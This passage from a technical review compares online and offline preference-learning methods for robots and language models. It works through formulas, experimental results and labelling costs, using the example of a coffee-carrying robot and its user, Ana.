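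|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 100,000 | 4,800 |
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 4,000 | 2,600 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 1,000 | 530 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 40 | 21 |

These numbers show how the formulas scale. They aren't forecasts, since the missing constants may be large. Repeated rounds have a big advantage only when coverage is poor and the policy must be precise, and the first batch still needs about C labels. The lower bound for stored data is also a worst case, because Kim and colleagues prove it with a starting policy built to make offline learning hard.

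### Exploring on purpose

Sampling from the current policy may still never produce the behaviour that Ana would like best. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, call this *passive exploration* because it relies on the policy's own randomness. They construct a case with two actions in which the reference policy almost never takes the better one, so the user almost never sees it. Online DPO is then likely to stay well short of the best policy for at least ½e^(1/(8β)) rounds, which is about 260 rounds when β = 0.02 and about 134,000 when β = 0.01.

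Their algorithm, XPO, relies on *optimism*, a standard principle in reinforcement learning. The robot acts as if behaviour it is unsure about were as good as the evidence allows. If this guess is right, the robot does well, and if it is wrong, the robot learns something useful. In each round, XPO samples one trajectory from the current policy and another, τ̃, from the reference. A person compares them, and the algorithm minimises

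$$\sum_{\text{all pairs}}\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}+\alpha\sum_i\log\pi(\tilde\tau_i)$$

The second term gets smaller as the policy becomes less likely to do what the reference does. If the reference nearly always lifts the cup low, the term pushes the policy towards other lifts. If Ana dislikes them, her answers raise the DPO loss and push the policy back. α controls how strongly the second term pushes, and in the theorem this push is weaker when more rounds are planned.

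XPO's guarantee depends on *coverability*, which is the coverage of the best possible dataset instead of the one that the reference happens to produce. If there are two paths and the reference takes one of them once in 1,000 attempts, its coverage constant is 1,000. A dataset split evenly between the paths would have a constant of 2, and so the coverability is 2. Leaving out minor factors, after T rounds the shortfall is at most about

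$$(V_{\max}+R_{\max})\,e^{2R_{\max}}\sqrt{\frac{C_{\text{cov}}\log|\Pi|}{T}}$$

R_max is the range of possible rewards, V_max limits how far policies can move from the reference, and |Π| is the number of policies under consideration. The exponential factor is a serious weakness because, for a fixed shortfall, the number of rounds T grows with e^(4R_max). Increasing the range from 5 to 10 points multiplies T by about 485 million.

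Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, trace this factor to the flat ends of the Bradley-Terry curve. Suppose the robot compares each of two new paths with an old one that Ana dislikes. The new paths score 8 and 10 points higher than the old one. Ana would reject the first about once in 3,000 comparisons and the second about once in 22,000, so telling them apart this way would take thousands of answers. If the robot showed her the two new paths together, she would pick the better one 88 per cent of the time.

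Chen and colleagues' algorithm, SE-POPO, therefore runs in stages, and the policy learned in each stage becomes the one used for comparison in the next. The number of labels then grows with the seventh power of the reward range, R_max, rather than exponentially, so doubling the range multiplies the number of labels by 128. The main proof assumes that the probability of each preference is a linear function of known features, though they extend the result to more general models.

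*Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) shows that optimism can also lead to the wrong comparisons. A robot might be unsure how two unfamiliar paths compare with a third that is actually the best. If an optimistic algorithm draws both paths from its current policy, it favours the two unfamiliar ones and keeps comparing them with each other, so Ana's answers never show that the third is better. Li and Yan prove that this can continue for exponentially many rounds, and that always comparing against a fixed, poor reference can be just as slow. They instead compare the current policy with the previous one, and prove that the total loss during learning then grows only polynomially with every parameter. Their proof covers only a finite list of actions with no prompt.

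In practice, the methods have differed much less than the theory might suggest. Chen and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter language model for three rounds, using labels from a reward model. On held-out prompts, the win rates were 73.3 per cent for SE-POPO, 73.0 for XPO and 72.4 for DPO with passive exploration. The starting model may already have produced good answers often enough that deliberate exploration added little.

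### When stored comparisons are enough

Stored data doesn't always have to contain the best behaviour. If Ana's reward is a weighted sum of height and time, comparisons between lifts of 8 and 12 cm can show how much she values height, and the robot can work out that 20 cm would be better. In the step-by-step example, the heights vary as much around 10 cm as around 20 cm, so coverage in Kim and colleagues' sense is perfect even though the data includes hardly any high lifts.

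Song and colleagues tested this in a synthetic problem with 100 possible responses described by 16 features. The 10,000 stored comparisons covered only 50 of the responses and left out the best one. DPO and RLHF both made the best response more likely. When the researchers removed the shared features, so that each response had to be learned separately, DPO raised the average probability of the unseen responses, even though the comparisons contained no information about whether those responses were good.

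The extrapolation's accuracy depends on the model. If Ana prefers a 20 cm lift to both 10 and 60, a weighted sum fitted to low lifts will still rank 60 above 20. A few stored comparisons at 60 cm would prevent this, which suggests choosing the stored behaviours deliberately instead of recording whatever the reference policy does. Kim and colleagues use classical experimental design to build such a dataset before training, spreading the examples across the features. Mixing this dataset with the policy's own behaviour removes the dependence on the reference policy's coverage.

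The case for fresh comparisons is therefore weaker when the stored data is varied and the reward model can represent what the user wants. Better theoretical rates for online learning are also irrelevant if nobody can collect more labels. Data quality still matters. Alfano, Sapora and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-Learning Objectives for Preference Optimization*, tested eight offline methods on simulated control tasks and found that most struggled when the labels were noisy or the trajectories were of mixed quality.

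### Where the theory doesn't fit robots

Song and colleagues, Kim and colleagues, Chen and colleagues, and Li and Yan treat a response as a single choice. Xie and colleagues allow a sequence of actions, but only if each action always has the same effect. A real cup can slip, so the same actions may end in a safe delivery or a spill. DPO's implicit reward is the same for both outcomes, even though Ana's reward is very different. Xie and colleagues believe the DPO objective needs further changes to suit such tasks.

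Long tasks also make coverage of whole trajectories very poor. The 12-second coffee delivery has 600 actions. If the new policy makes each action just 1 per cent more likely than the reference policy does, the whole trajectory becomes about 390 times as likely (1.01⁶⁰⁰). At 5 per cent per action, the ratio is about 5 trillion. Ordinary reinforcement learning can work with coverage of individual states and actions, which may be far better, but Xie and colleagues expect DPO-based methods to need coverage of whole trajectories.

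Continuous actions cause a similar problem. XPO's coverability is at most the number of possible actions raised to the power of the number of steps. With two actions and 600 steps, that limit is about 4 × 10¹⁸⁰, and an arm that can move by any amount has infinitely many actions. Coverability can be much lower if the policies differ in only a few ways, such as how high they lift the cup. Such a small difference may be realistic when adjusting a competent policy slightly, but it is doubtful for a large network that has to learn a whole task.

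The theory also covers only the number of labels, not the risks of collecting them. On a real arm, an optimistic experiment might spill the coffee. However, a robot with a motion planner can plan a careful 20 cm lift and show it to Ana. The 1-in-1,000 problem mainly affects learned policies that can produce such a lift only by chance.

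## What happens when both approaches get the same number of labels?

Christiano and colleagues tried this comparison using stored behaviour from a barely trained policy. Ana's robot already carries cups, so comparisons that start from a competent policy are more useful here. The largest of these trained a language model. The closest match on robots compares several ways of learning from fresh labels, which is a slightly different question.

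### A tenfold saving on a language model

At Google DeepMind, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, compared four versions of RLHF. All four start from the same Gemma language model with 9 billion parameters. They differ in which responses the rater compares and how often the policy changes:

| Method | Responses compared | When the policy changes | Choice of pair |
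|---|---|---|---|
| Offline RLHF | The starting policy's | After all the labels | Random |
| Periodic RLHF | The latest policy's | After every 25,600 labels | Random |
| Online RLHF | The current policy's | After every 64 labels | Random |
| Information-directed exploration | The current policy's | After every 64 labels | Most informative pair among 16 responses |

The test measured how often each trained model beat the starting model on 1,000 new prompts. Information-directed exploration needed fewer than 20,000 labels to reach the win rate that offline RLHF reached with 200,000. Periodic and online RLHF also did much better than offline RLHF, so choosing which pair of responses to label explains only part of the reduction in labels.

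For each prompt, the current policy generates 16 responses, which form 120 possible pairs. The algorithm requests a label for the pair on which the predictions of 100 small networks attached to the reward model differ most. In one example, the prompt asked whether a comment was positive or negative. The least informative pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral."

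After 64 answers, the algorithm adjusts the reward model and then the policy. For a response Y compared with Y′, the main part of the policy update is

$$\left(p(Y\succ Y')-\tfrac{1}{2}+\epsilon\right)\nabla\log\pi(Y)$$

where p is the reward model's probability that Y wins. A KL penalty also keeps the policy close to a running average of its recent versions. Every pair enters in both orders. If p is 0.8 and ε is zero, the better response gets a push of +0.3 and the worse one a push of −0.3. With an illustrative ε of 0.05, the pushes become +0.35 and −0.25.

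Asghari and colleagues call ε an *affirmative nudge*. Without it, online training improved the model for a while and then ruined it. They could avoid this by lowering the learning rate or going back to an earlier version, but both reduced performance. They don't explain why the nudge works. It may counter something like the likelihood displacement seen in DPO.

All of these labels came from a simulator rather than people. A reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Google had trained on real human choices, scored both responses, and the system then picked one at random using the Bradley-Terry probability. Asghari and colleagues argue that the simulator is much larger than the 9-billion-parameter models, so its choices are more complex than those models can represent, as human choices may be too. This is a fair response to the concern that the test was too easy. But the simulated rater makes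 mistakes exactly as the learning algorithm assumes, and the same simulator judged the final win rates. A policy that learned the simulator's quirks would score well whether or not people liked its responses, and the online versions had more chances to find those quirks because they kept receiving labels on their latest responses.

The paper's most striking number, a 1,000-fold gain, is an extrapolation. Asghari and colleagues fit the curve

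$$w(n)=1-\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b}$$

to each method's win rate w after n labels, with its own a and b. They then read off that a million online labels should match a billion offline ones. They had 200,000 training prompts with one label each, so the online figure lies at least five times beyond their data and the offline figure 5,000 times beyond. For the gain to grow from 10 at 20,000 labels to 1,000 at a million, the online curve's exponent b must be about 2.2 times the offline one's. If the true ratio were 2.0, the gain at a million labels would be 500.

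The tenfold saving also applies only to labels. For every label, the online algorithm generates 32 responses, 16 to the prompt used for the label and 16 to another prompt used only to train the policy. Offline RLHF generates about four. To reach the same win rate, the online version needs up to 640,000 responses and the offline version about 800,000. Generating text is fast, but a robot would need 89 days of nonstop work to make 640,000 coffee deliveries of 12 seconds each.

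Part of the advantage that researchers attribute to online learning may come from having a reward model. When Asghari and colleagues trained the policy directly on online labels, it did somewhat better than offline RLHF but much worse than online RLHF. Zhang (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, investigates why iterative DPO, which trains a language model in rounds, beats offline DPO. The experiments suggest that the advantage comes from the separate preference model that iterative DPO uses. An offline method that first learns such a model and then trains the policy on its predictions performed about as well as iterative DPO and took about 42 per cent less time to train. Having a reward model can't explain the tenfold gap, though, because the offline version in that comparison also had one.

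### How PrefPI changes a robot's habits

Rho and colleagues tested whether preferences can teach a robot something that its starting policy practically never does. Their method, PrefPI, runs in rounds. The current policy makes a batch of rollouts, and the user picks the best 40 per cent. The network then trains in two modes. The preferred mode imitates the trajectories that the user picked, and the general mode imitates every successful trajectory so far. When the robot acts, *classifier-free guidance*, a technique from image generation, combines the two:

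$$v=v_{\text{general}}+w\,(v_{\text{preferred}}-v_{\text{general}})$$

Here v is the velocity in a flow-matching policy. With w = 1, the robot simply imitates the preferred trajectories. With w = 5, the setting on the real arm, it exaggerates whatever distinguishes them from the rest. In terms of probabilities, the idealised result is

$$p_w\propto p_{\text{general}}\left(\frac{p_{\text{preferred}}}{p_{\text{general}}}\right)^{w}$$

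Suppose lift heights follow a bell curve centered on 10 cm in the general mode, and one with the same spread centered on 11 cm in the preferred mode. With w = 5, the combined policy lifts to 15 cm on average. Combining the modes this way lets PrefPI go beyond the trajectories that the user picked, but it can also cause failures, because the network may have few examples of how to carry a cup safely at 15 cm.

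Picking the top 20 of 50 gives only coarse information. A trajectory better than 60 per cent of the policy's attempts has about an even chance of being picked, and one better than 80 per cent has a chance of more than 99 per cent, so the selection hardly distinguishes good attempts from excellent ones. But a better trajectory never has a lower chance of being picked than a worse one, and Rho and colleagues use this to prove that increasing w never makes the policy worse on average by the user's standards. The proof assumes that the general mode matches the current policy exactly, but in practice it also learns from earlier rounds to preserve variety.

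The real arm went from 10.7 to 19.8 cm with 150 labelled trajectories, but three more rounds took it only to 20.4 cm. In a separate test with five rounds of 30 trajectories, the arm cut its average delivery time from 19.8 to 10.8 seconds. It also learned to throw the cube 4.5 times as far. Success rates mostly stayed above 90 per cent. In simulation, the method raised a bowl's maximum height by 65 per cent with 320 labelled trajectories, but pushing the policy further from its original behaviour sometimes lowered the success rate by 20 to 30 percentage points.

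These preferences were unusually simple. In the simulated lifting test, the bowl's maximum height alone determined which successful trajectories counted as preferred, and Rho and colleagues describe no human raters. Ana wants a higher lift but will wait only so long for it, so her choices would push the policy toward higher lifts less consistently.

### Five methods with equal labels

Rho and colleagues then compared PrefPI with four other methods on simulated robot arms. Each method started from the same diffusion policy and received 50 labelled trajectories per round. Filtered imitation copies the preferred trajectories. The DPO method is Diffusion-DPO. The RLHF-style method comes from *FDPP* (2025), which fits a reward model and then tunes the diffusion policy by reinforcement learning. DSRL also learns a reward, but leaves the diffusion policy unchanged and learns which starting noise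 leads to good actions.

On three tasks, the user wanted behavior that the starting policy rarely produced: dropping a can further to one side, finishing sooner, or approaching an object by a longer detour. On three others, successful trajectories counted as preferred, and the starting policy already succeeded about half the time.

| Method | When the wanted behaviour was rare | When it was already common |
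|---|---|---|
| PrefPI | Largest change on two of three tasks | Among the two best |
| FDPP | Largest change on the detour task, no meaningful gain in speed | Much worse |
| DPO | Clear change, but smaller than PrefPI's | Behind the two best |
| Filtered imitation | Little change | Slightly ahead of PrefPI on two of three tasks |
| DSRL | Little change | Behind the two best |

Filtered imitation did well where good attempts were common because the robot only had to repeat them more reliably. If Ana's robot already lifts the cup to 20 cm half the time, it may only need to copy those lifts. Rho and colleagues suggest that FDPP may have done poorly on the same tasks because it fitted a reward model to only 50 labelled trajectories per round, and errors in the reward then carried over into reinforcement learning.

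On the detour task, FDPP changed the robot's path more than PrefPI did and also kept a higher success rate, while PrefPI's fell to about 30 per cent. FDPP's extra rollouts for reinforcement learning may have helped. The starting policy's detours also varied very little, averaging 1.90 cm with a standard deviation of 0.022 cm over 250 rollouts, so there was little difference between the preferred trajectories and the rest for guidance to amplify.

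Rho and colleagues tested the effect of variety by training two versions of a bowl-carrying policy, each on 100 generated demonstrations averaging 15 cm in height. PrefPI reached about 24 cm with more than 85 per cent success when the demonstrations ranged from 12.5 to 17.5 cm, compared with about 20 cm and roughly 50 per cent success when they ranged only from 14 to 16 cm. A company could therefore help later users by recording varied demonstrations, even if it doesn't know which variation they will want.

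The experiment can't show whether online labels beat offline ones, because every method, including DPO, got fresh labels in every round. Rho and colleagues did this to give the other methods a fair chance. They also capped how much DPO could gain from making rejected actions less likely. The learned reward in *FDPP* stays near zero outside the region its training rollouts visited, so it needs fresh labels to score new behaviour.

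Nobody in this study tested a single round of offline DPO on the detour task or on the bowl-carrying policy with varied demonstrations. It would probably have done badly on the detour task. If the detours follow a bell curve, the longest of 250 would be about 1.96 cm, only 0.06 cm above average, so stored labels would barely show what the user wanted. The outcome for the bowl-carrying policy is harder to guess.

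### Choosing questions about stored behaviour

A robot can also record its behaviour in advance and choose which recordings to ask about as the answers come in. *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning* (Shin, Brown and Dragan, 2021) calls this OPAL. The robot asks about the pair of stored segments on which several reward networks disagree most. It then trains its policy with offline reinforcement learning, so it makes no new rollouts until training ends. In a small simulated maze, a policy trained with 15 labels performed almost as well as one trained with the true reward for a million recorded steps.

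Before trusting such results, it helps to check whether the labels mattered. In *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023) replaced the true reward in standard datasets with a constant. On expert recordings of a running robot, the policy trained with the constant collected a reward of 511, compared with 468 for the policy trained with the true reward. The recordings were good enough that imitating them sufficed. But in a larger maze with varied recordings, the constant cut the score from 135 to 31.

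Shin and colleagues therefore concentrated on five datasets where the reward made a difference. In their results, 100 is the performance reached with the true reward and 0 is that of a random policy:

| Stored data | Random questions | Questions chosen by disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Small maze | 78 | 94 |
| Larger maze | 72 | 86 |
| Running | 96 | 114 |
| Merging traffic | 110 | 89 |
| Kitchen tasks | 80 | 105 |

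The paper reports that choosing questions by disagreement beat choosing them at random on all five datasets, but its figures show random questions ahead on merging traffic. Each number averages only three training runs, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. Still, on the other four datasets, choosing better questions helped without any new behaviour.

A policy trained on stored recordings can also learn a behaviour that none of them shows in full. In one test, the recordings showed a point moving between random places in an open maze, and one of the researchers labelled pairs of short clips to teach it to circle anticlockwise. No recording contained a full circle, but the policy learned to join pieces of different recordings into a continuous loop. All six participants in a user study also taught it this behaviour. In another test, random movements of a cart kept a pole upright for 23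 of 200 steps on average, and the learned policy kept it upright for 111.

For Ana, this means the robot could combine a high lift from one recording with a careful descent from another, as long as some recording contains a high lift.

### Ten labels per task

In *OPRIDE*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) reduce the budget to ten labels per task, each comparing two stored 50-step segments. They argue that disagreement between reward networks is a poor basis for choosing what the robot should ask. Two networks may disagree strongly about how bad it is to hold the cup sideways, but the answer won't change the robot's behaviour if neither network would lead it to hold the cup that way.

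OPRIDE instead compares *value functions*, which estimate how much reward the robot can expect to collect. It trains one for each reward network and looks for the segments A and B that maximise

$$\left|\left(V_1(A)-V_2(A)\right)-\left(V_1(B)-V_2(B)\right)\right|$$

Suppose V₁ gives A 8 points and B 3, while V₂ gives A 4 and B 7. The expression equals 8, and Ana's answer will favour one function over the other. If V₂ instead gave A 6 points and B 1, the expression would be zero. The functions' scores would still differ, but both would put A 5 points above B, so her answer couldn't distinguish between them.

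A separate change makes the policy more cautious. Wherever the value estimates vary most, OPRIDE gives future rewards less weight, so that mistakes in the learned reward have less chance to add up over time. Yang and colleagues tested the two changes separately on seven Meta-World tasks. Averaging their scores gives:

| Questions | Cautious training | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Random | No | 46 |
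| Random | Yes | 58 |
| Chosen by disagreement between rewards | Yes | 57 |
| Chosen by OPRIDE | Yes | 83 |

Selecting which questions to ask gained about 25 points over asking random ones here, but only with the right criterion. Selecting them by disagreement between rewards did no better than chance. About two thirds of the gain came from two tasks, inserting a peg and sweeping. On pressing a button behind a wall, the gain was half a point.

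Yang and colleagues also trained policies with useless rewards, and the comparison shows which tasks needed the labels. On sweeping, OPRIDE scored 79, while ten random questions and a reward of zero everywhere both scored 29, so the random questions apparently taught the robot nothing useful. On pushing an object, however, OPRIDE scored 59 and the zero reward scored 57. On kicking a ball, reversing the true reward gave 44, almost as good as OPRIDE's 45. Ten well-chosen labels can be enough for some tasks, but a high score after ten labels doesn't always mean the labels caused it.

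About 5 per cent of the recordings came from a scripted controller with noise added to its actions. The labels may therefore mainly have to guide the robot towards behaviour already in the dataset, which takes much less information than teaching the task from scratch.

### Better questions or new behaviour?

*Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2024) is the clearest attempt to separate the two effects. Its method, Sim-OPRL, uses stored trajectories to learn a model of how actions change the world, then simulates new trajectories in that model and collects the user's preferences about them. Ana might watch an animation of a lift that the arm has never performed.

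The method trains several reward networks and finds the best policy under each. It simulates these policies and asks the user to compare the two trajectories whose ranking the networks disagree about most. Each simulated policy could therefore be the best one, given the user's answers so far. The method also penalises behaviour that leads to situations where its model of the world is unreliable. If the stored lifts range from 8 to 12 cm, it might simulate a 13 cm lift but avoid a 40 cm one.

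Pace and colleagues counted how many labels each of four methods needed to score within 20 points of the best possible policy on a 0-to-100 scale. The last column is for the method that collects labels on rollouts from the real environment, which was a simulator in these tests.

| Task | Stored, random questions | Stored, chosen questions | Simulated rollouts | Real rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
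| Small abstract problem | 32 | 30 | 4 | 4 |
| Grid navigation | 105 | 66 | 49 | 32 |
| Four-room navigation | 92 | 53 | 41 | 25 |
| Running | 108 | 71 | 50 | 36 |

On the last three tasks, choosing better stored questions cut the average number of labels from 102 to 63. Asking about new behaviour in the real environment cut it further, to 31. The two effects were similar in size, and together they reduced the number of labels by a factor of about three.

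New behaviour mattered more in two other problems. In the small abstract problem, choosing among stored trajectories hardly helped, while using simulated ones cut the number of labels from 30 to 4. In a simulation of patients with sepsis, choosing questions from stored data took 642 labels, using simulated rollouts took 225, and using real rollouts took 75.

This somewhat overstates the value of fresh behaviour, because the columns also differ in other ways. Sim-OPRL requests labels on policies that might be best, while the stored method requests them where the predicted answers are most uncertain. Yang and colleagues' results suggest that this difference alone can save many labels. Real rollouts also teach the robot how its actions affect the world, so it can plan better even if the user's answers add no information.

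The simulated version depends heavily on the quality of that model. According to Pace and colleagues, the number of labels grows roughly as

$$\frac{1}{(\varepsilon-\varepsilon_T)^2}$$

where ε is the acceptable shortfall and ε_T is the part due to errors in the model of the world. If the target is 20 points and model errors already cost 10, the robot needs four times as many labels as it would with a perfect model. If they cost 15, it needs 16 times as many. A liquid that can spill is hard to model, so a coffee robot might lose much of the benefit.

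Yang and colleagues draw a more favourable conclusion about stored data. Their theory has one error term for the recordings and another for the labels. A large set of recordings reduces the first and also lets the robot learn how the world works. They argue that the robot can then learn more from each question than in purely online learning. This fits with Pace and colleagues' finding that larger datasets reduced the number of labels needed. It may be best to store a lot of unlabelled behaviour first and ask the questions later.

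### The experiment nobody ran

None of these studies compares offline and online learning with real users on the same robot and tasks, using equal numbers of labels and rollouts. Asghari and colleagues come closest to matching the number of labels, but they use simulated raters and text. Rho and colleagues use a real robot arm but have no offline version. Pace and colleagues test both offline and online learning, but not on a physical robot.

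A useful experiment would test every combination of stored or fresh behaviour with random or selected questions. All four combinations would start from the same policy, use the same learning algorithm and allow perhaps 150 rollouts and 100 labels. In the stored versions, the starting policy would produce all 150 rollouts before the user answered any questions. In the fresh versions, the rollouts would be spread over several rounds. Each user would then compare the resulting behaviours without knowing which method produced them. The users' preferences would have to include trade-offs, such as Ana's between height and time, and some behaviour that the starting policy rarely shows.

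This experiment would be possible but would take a lot of robot time. If 70 per cent of users truly preferred the behaviour learned online, about 50 users would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting that preference. At 20 seconds per rollout, the two fresh versions would need about 83 hours of robot time, plus time to reset the table. The two stored versions could share 150 rollouts among all the users, which would take less than an hour in total. The two approaches would be equal if rollouts were counted per user, but a company with thousands of customers would have to record the stored set only once.

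## What does a label cost, and what can replace it?

A shared dataset and questions for one user are easier to compare in hours than in label counts. If each answer takes 5 seconds, the slow end of what Christiano and colleagues measured for short clips, collecting 20,000 labels for the dataset takes about 28 hours, while 100 answers from Ana take about 8 minutes. If her robot also makes 150 new rollouts of 30 seconds each, those take another 75 minutes, plus the time to reset the table.

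The stored labels need recordings too. Suppose they cover 1,000 rollouts of the same length, so that each rollout appears in 40 comparisons on average. Recording the rollouts takes just over 8 hours of robot time, but the company does it only once.

| Users | Human time, shared dataset | Human time, questioning each user | Robot time, shared dataset | Robot time, questioning each user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
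| 1 | 28 hours | 8 minutes | 8 hours | 75 minutes |
| 10 | 28 hours | 1.4 hours | 8 hours | 12.5 hours |
| 200 | 28 hours | 28 hours | 8 hours | 250 hours |
| 1,000 | 28 hours | 139 hours | 8 hours | 1,250 hours |

The shared dataset uses less robot time with seven or more users, but it saves human time only beyond 200 users. If robot and human time cost the same per hour, the dataset becomes cheaper overall at about 26 users. That figure drops to about 9 if robot time costs ten times as much as human time, and rises to about 108 if human time costs ten times as much as robot time.

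These estimates are based on assumed numbers of labels, and the two approaches may not teach the robot equally well. Paid annotators would probably spend the 28 hours, whereas the 8 minutes would be Ana's own time. She doesn't have to watch the 75 minutes of rollouts. The robot would do them in five rounds of 15 minutes, and after each round she would answer 20 questions in under two minutes. A robot with a motion planner could skip the rollouts and show her animations of planned paths instead.

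Five seconds is probably too short to judge a whole coffee delivery. In *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions* (2025), 25 people designed signals for a robot, and each query took them 27 seconds on average. At that rate, Ana's 100 answers would take 45 minutes and the stored set would take 150 hours. With equal hourly costs, the break-even point rises from 26 to 79 users, because human time becomes a larger share of the total cost.

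Asking about every pair quickly becomes impractical. *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026), on assistive robots for people with paralysis, calculates that a full comparison of 18 robot configurations takes 153 questions. The researchers stopped participants after 30 minutes to prevent extreme fatigue, which left under 12 seconds per question. Many of those questions are redundant, since a ranking of 18 options contains only about 53 bits of information.

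Showing trajectories as still pictures can save time. *CRED* (2026), a method that designs both the scene and the trajectories, drew each trajectory as arrows on a picture and asked six questions per task. Participants found its questions easier and less mentally demanding than those of the two methods it was compared with. A picture with arrows would show the cup's route but not its speed.

### How people's answers differ from computed ones

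Most benchmarks use scripts instead of people to compare clips. A script can rank two clips whose rewards differ by a thousandth of a point, but a person can't. In *Hand-centric Human-to-Robot Trajectory Transfer from Video Demonstrations via Object Category-agnostic Temporal Localization* (2026), ten participants compared clips of successful robot executions and could answer 0 for no preference. They preferred one method in 69.7 per cent of all comparisons and 80.4 per cent of those without ties, which implies that about 13 per cent were ties.

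If an interface has no tie option, people have to guess when two segments look equally good. *PAWS* (2026), a method for learning from segments, offered no tie option when it collected 500 human comparisons for each of two simulated robot-arm tasks. If 13 per cent of those pairs looked equally good, about 65 answers per task were guesses. One version of the method still did significantly better than every competing method at opening a door. The ten people who gave the labels had little reason to disagree about whether a door was opening.

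People also get clear cases wrong. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gave expert users 21 minutes with each of two labelling tools. They made errors in 12.8 per cent of their preferences when comparing pairs and 10.8 per cent when comparing groups. By the earlier formula for noisy answers, these error rates give about 0.45 and 0.51 bits per preference. The groupwise tool also collected more preferences and led to a better policy in seven of ten sessions. If the tools were equally good, one would still lead by at least that much fairly often by chance, so the policy result is only suggestive.

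*B-Pref* tried to make scripted teachers more realistic by changing one thing at a time:

| Teacher | How it answers |
|---|---|
| Oracle | Always picks the clip with the higher reward |
| Stochastic | Picks at random with Bradley-Terry probabilities |
| Mistake | Reverses 10 per cent of the oracle's answers |
| Skip | Gives no answer if both clips are poor |
| Equal | Calls clips equally good if their rewards are close |
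| Myopic | Gives more weight to the end of each clip |

The myopic teacher multiplies a step's reward by 0.9 for every step that follows it. In a 25-step clip, the first step counts 8 per cent as much as the last, and the final ten steps carry 70 per cent of the weight. If Ana judged deliveries this way, she could overlook a dangerously low path at the start because the landing was gentle.

The skip and equal teachers use a threshold set at 10 per cent of the average reward the current policy would collect in a clip of the same length, so the threshold rises as the robot improves. If that average is 20 points, the equal teacher treats any difference below 2 points as a tie.

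PEBBLE and an updated version of Christiano and colleagues' method often did badly with the mistake and stochastic teachers. Ties and skipped questions sometimes helped, and on harder tasks, such as four-legged walking, they were more useful than a perfect answer to every question. Softening the labels to allow for errors made little difference. These results are from 2021, and later methods may handle mistakes better. Still, the results add to the case for an "about equal" option and suggest letting Ana skip questions too.

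A wrong answer can do more harm than a missing one. If a user skips one question in ten and answers the rest correctly, the robot loses 10 per cent of the information it could have received. If she answers every question but gets one in ten wrong, the calculated loss is 47 per cent.

None of these teachers gets tired or changes its mind. Ana may think she wants a very high lift until she has watched a few slow deliveries. A robot that trusts all her answers equally will then aim for a mix of her old and new preferences. Repeating some questions later in the session would help detect this. If she made independent mistakes 10 per cent of the time, her two answers to a repeated question would differ 18 per cent of the time. A much higher rate would suggest fatigue or a real change of preference.

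The way the robot presents a question might also change the answer. *The Impact of VR and 2D Interfaces on Human Feedback* (2025) tested this by asking each participant the same 25 navigation questions in virtual reality and in two flat-screen views. Each participant took about an hour to give the 75 answers and fill in the questionnaires.

### Getting more from each interaction

A robot can learn more from each question by showing the user more than two trajectories. *Improving through Interaction* (2026) asked participants to rank three at a time. Each ranking implies three pairwise preferences and can contain up to 2.6 bits, compared with 1 bit for a single choice between two trajectories. The study stopped at three to limit how much participants had to remember, and a pilot showed that people also needed a way to look back at earlier trajectories.

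People also reveal preferences while using a robot for something else. In *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions*, participants could browse behaviours and try the appealing ones on the real robot. Each choice took 9 seconds on average, a third of the time a query took. The system learned features of the robot's behaviour by comparing the behaviours participants tried with those they ignored. It would still need feedback to learn how much a particular user values each feature.

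A person who takes control of the robot gives it still more information. If Ana takes hold of the arm and raises it from 10 to 20 cm, she shows the robot what it did wrong and also what to do instead. Xia, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Robotic Policy Learning via Human-assisted Action Preference Optimization*, turned such interventions into preferences about individual actions. An operator watches the robot and takes over when it is about to fail. The system marks the ten actions before the takeover as undesirable and everything else as desirable. It then trains the policy to maximise

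$$v=\begin{cases}\lambda_D\,\sigma(r-z_0)&\text{for a desirable action}\\\lambda_U\,\sigma(z_0-r)&\text{for an undesirable action}\end{cases}$$

where r is the log of the action's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one, and z₀ is the KL divergence between the two policies. Both are zero at first, so σ is 0.5. If training doubles the probability of a good action and z₀ is 0.1, σ rises to 0.64. The method needs no pairs, which is convenient because a robot that has just knocked over a cup can't easily return to the same state and try something else.

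The weights λ address a problem with policies that output movements as tokens. Two different tokens may stand for almost the same movement, but a standard loss ignores that similarity. Xia and colleagues therefore convert the policy's tokens back into movements to set the weights. A desirable action gets more weight when the policy's movement is far from it, and an undesirable action gets more weight when the policy's movement is close to it.

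The experiments used 50 trajectories with interventions for each of four simulated tasks. For a real arm fitting a square onto a stick, they used 20 such trajectories, collected after the policy was trained on 100 demonstrations.

| Method | Average success in simulation | Success on the real arm |
|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 40.5% | 65% |
| Imitating demonstrations and interventions | 39% | 65% |
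| DPO with artificial failures | 37% | – |
| Trajectory-level DPO | 41.5% | 75% |
| The formula above without the adaptive weights (KTO) | 44.5% | – |
| Xia and colleagues' full method | 48% | 85% |

The artificial failures were the policy's own actions with random noise added, and the robot learned less from them than from its real mistakes. The real arm succeeded in only four more of 20 trials, although success rates on two other real tasks also rose, from 70 to 90 per cent and from 85 to 100 per cent. The method depends on the operator reacting quickly. At 20 actions a second, ten actions last half a second, so if the operator intervenes a second too late, the original mistake counts as desirable.

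Tang and colleagues used even shorter interventions for PreferenceFlow, their method for steering a frozen policy. They collected 50 episodes for each insertion task, and in each one the operator controlled the arm for a total of 2 to 5 seconds. That is about two to four minutes of control per task, but someone also had to watch the rest of each attempt. If each attempt lasted 30 seconds, watching all 50 would take 25 minutes.

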